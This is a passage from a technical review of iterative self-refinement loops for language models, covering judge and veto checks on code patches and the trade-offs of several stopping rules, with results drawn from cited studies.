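The last two rows differ in whether the judge's mistakes in the two orders are related. If they are unrelated, the judge approves a harmful change only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the judge prefers the wrong answer regardless of order, the second comparison adds nothing. A model judging its own revision is likely to be closer to the last row. When only one answer is right, the judge also has to identify it, and 80% accuracy is optimistic for many models because their self-knowledge is limited.

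**A second model with a veto.** In the weakest of these checks, a second model judges whether a change looks good enough, without comparing it directly with the draft. If the model vetoes the change, the draft stays as it was. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, combined a veto with tests on patches from an agent that repairs bugs in Google's own code. Programmers review the agent's patches.

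Their system first discards patches that fail to build or that break existing tests, then those for which the agent's last test run failed. A language model then uses the bug report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do. In a separate call, a model compares the patch with this description and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The researchers point out that the description can be wrong and lead to a wrong verdict.

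Before the agent starts, another model can also decline a bug that looks too hard. Cambronero and colleagues call this abstention, and it leaves the code unchanged, as a no-op does. They tested both measures on 174 human-reported bugs, using tests the agent had not seen to decide whether a patch worked.

| Measures in use | Share of the remaining patches that worked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11% |
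| Declining some bugs | 21% |
| Vetoing some patches | 29% |
| Both, moderate settings | 35% |
| Both, strict settings | 53% |

On 198 bugs that software reported automatically, the veto raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. These figures describe the patches that programmers would see. A veto can't repair anything, and the strict settings produced patches for fewer bugs. Even under those settings, nearly half of the remaining patches failed. Every bug in the main test needed a code change, so the results don't show how well the veto protects code that is already right.

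### Rules for stopping

A refinement loop that checks its revisions still needs a stopping rule. The rules in use range from a simple limit on the number of rounds to an estimate of the value of another round.

| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of rounds | A number chosen in advance | Revises right drafts and may stop too soon on hard ones |
| Approval by a critic | A critic | Ends on a wrong draft or never accepts a right one |
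| Text has stopped changing | The last few drafts and a cut-off | Ends on a stable wrong answer |
| Estimated quality above a threshold | A trusted score, the cost of a round and the likely improvement | Accepts a draft with an inflated score |
| Probability of being right, from noisy checks | Error rates for the checker and the reviser | Misjudges drafts if the estimated rates are wrong |

**Fixed rounds.** The best fixed number of rounds varies by task because b, f and the share of right drafts vary. If the developer expects most drafts to be above the break-even confidence, the best number is zero. The choice also depends on the resources each round uses. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), the best fixed number rose with the value placed on a better program.

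**A critic's approval.** Stopping when a critic approves avoids some needless rounds, but a mistaken critic can end the loop too early or too late. *ATLAS* (2026) notes that in Self-Refine, a well-known loop of this kind, the critic often accepts the first draft, so most questions get one check and no revision. A critic that often raises false alarms causes needless revisions instead. *ATLAS* also describes a setting that requires the critic to reject the work until there are at least three drafts, which forces revisions even when the first draft is right.

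A refinement loop can stop when the text stops changing. Checking for this takes little compute because it needs no judgement of quality. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of published machine-learning papers ten times each. They instructed it to avoid needless rewording and leave sentences alone if they were already as good as possible. At the most predictable setting, the first round changed an average of about 6% of each text, and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

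One suggested rule is to stop when two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%. A judge model preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it compared, though it found slightly more unnecessary change in the final versions than after one round. The revision model can return a text unchanged, but it usually did so only after rewriting the text in its own style, which is too late to protect a good human draft.

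An answer can stop changing while it is still wrong. On two of McAndrews's HumanEval tasks, every model kept using the same nonexistent name, although the error message identified it. A rule that ends the loop only when the text stops changing could return a program that crashes, which running a test would reveal.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compared drafts by meaning instead of spelling. Software represented each draft's meaning as a list of numbers, and the loop stopped after two very small changes in a row. On 60 HotpotQA questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than six fixed rounds, with almost the same quality score. But returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and scored slightly higher (0.700 compared with 0.670), though the difference could be due to chance.

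One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, which needs a one-word answer. The meaning had settled by the fourth draft, where the loop stopped, but the text had grown from 16 words in the first draft to 162.

Choosing each question's highest-scoring round after the fact would have raised the average score to 0.785. Shrivastava takes this as a sign that much better drafts existed but no practical rule could find them. The true gain is probably smaller, because the judge's scores were noisy and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Having the judge score every round made the loop more than twice as expensive as six fixed rounds, without improving the result.

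*AstroReview* (2025) describes a system for improving telescope proposals that stops revising when successive drafts are very similar and their scores have settled, or after three rounds. Using similarity or stable scores alone could stop the loop too early, for example when the reviser makes only a superficial edit in response to a serious criticism.

**A threshold on estimated quality.** Hammar and colleagues asked when another round is worth its price. They scored programs from 0 to 1, with 0 for any program that failed its tests and higher scores for those that used less time and memory. The loop always kept the best program so far, so a bad revision cost money but could not lower the score. Another round is worthwhile only when

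value of a full point of score × expected improvement > cost of the round.

Suppose a full point is worth $1 and a round costs one cent. If the next round is expected to add 0.03 points, that gain is worth three cents and the loop should continue. If the expected gain is 0.005 points, it is worth only half a cent and the loop should stop. Because expected gains shrink as the score rises, there is one score at which the next round's expected gain is worth exactly what the round costs, and the loop should stop once the best program reaches it. This threshold is the same in every round, and the best score never falls, so it stays above the threshold after passing it.

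The researchers estimated the expected improvements from 50 programming tasks and tested the threshold rule on another 50, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. The rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values the researchers placed on quality. It also beat an earlier adaptive rule.

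The method depends on a reliable score. If a judge model overrates one bad draft, the loop will keep that draft and may stop immediately. The calculation also assumes that the expected improvement depends only on the current score. A program that scores 0.6 after five failed attempts to improve it is probably harder to improve than one that scores 0.6 at the start, so the rule may keep revising such programs for too long.

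**Stopping when the checks are noisy.** Wu, Shen and colleagues designed a stopping rule for checkers that make mistakes. They run the checker eight times on the current answer and use Bayes' rule to turn its votes into a probability that the answer is right. The loop stops if this probability is at least f/(f + b). The rule needs four rates: the reviser's f and b, and the rates at which the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The researchers estimated f and b from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts and revisions, and the checker's error rates from its repeated votes.

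The number of votes needed to keep a draft depends on the reviser. For Qwen2.5-3B under ordinary conditions, f was 0.42 and b was 0.02, so the break-even confidence was 95%. Calculated from the published rates, the chance that the first answer is right is 92% with six votes out of eight, so the model should revise it. With seven votes the chance is 99%, so the model should stop.

The researchers also stress-tested the reviser by giving it an altered copy of the problem. This raised b to 0.79 and lowered the break-even confidence to 0.29. A draft with five votes then has a 75% chance of being right, which is enough to keep it, but a draft with four has only a 27% chance, just below break-even. In one case, a correct answer of $75 got four votes, and the reviser changed it to $40 because its copy said "17 minutes" instead of "10 minutes". The checker had the original problem but still gave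 the wrong answer six votes, so the loop accepted it.

The table shows the share of final answers that are right under two ordinary rules, the rule based on four rates, and a more cautious rule that replaces the best answer so far only if a new one gets at least five more votes.

| Model and problem given to the reviser | No revision | Five fixed rounds | Rule based on four rates | Five-vote margin |
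| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, the rule based on four rates finished 60.6 points above five fixed rounds but only 2.2 points above doing nothing, and that smaller gap could be chance. The altered problems also make fixed rounds look worse than they would in most uses. Under ordinary conditions, five fixed rounds gave the best result.

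In the third row, the checker, Llama-3-8B, was almost useless because it accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The estimation procedure put its rate of rejecting right answers at 8%, when the true figure was 61%. Under the rule, a right answer's few votes therefore counted as strong evidence that it was wrong, and the answer went to a reviser that spoiled 94% of right answers.

The five-vote margin prevented most of this damage because it needs no estimate of the four rates. Simply choosing the answer with the most votes would have finished 45 points lower. But the margin also misses some repairs, so it came last among the three revising rules in the first row.

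None of these rules can predict a sudden change. In another experiment, a tight length limit cut off many first answers, and two rounds of revision raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. The researchers then began altering the problems, and by the sixth round accuracy had fallen to 12%. The rule based on four rates ended with 69% accuracy because it relied on rates from the first round.
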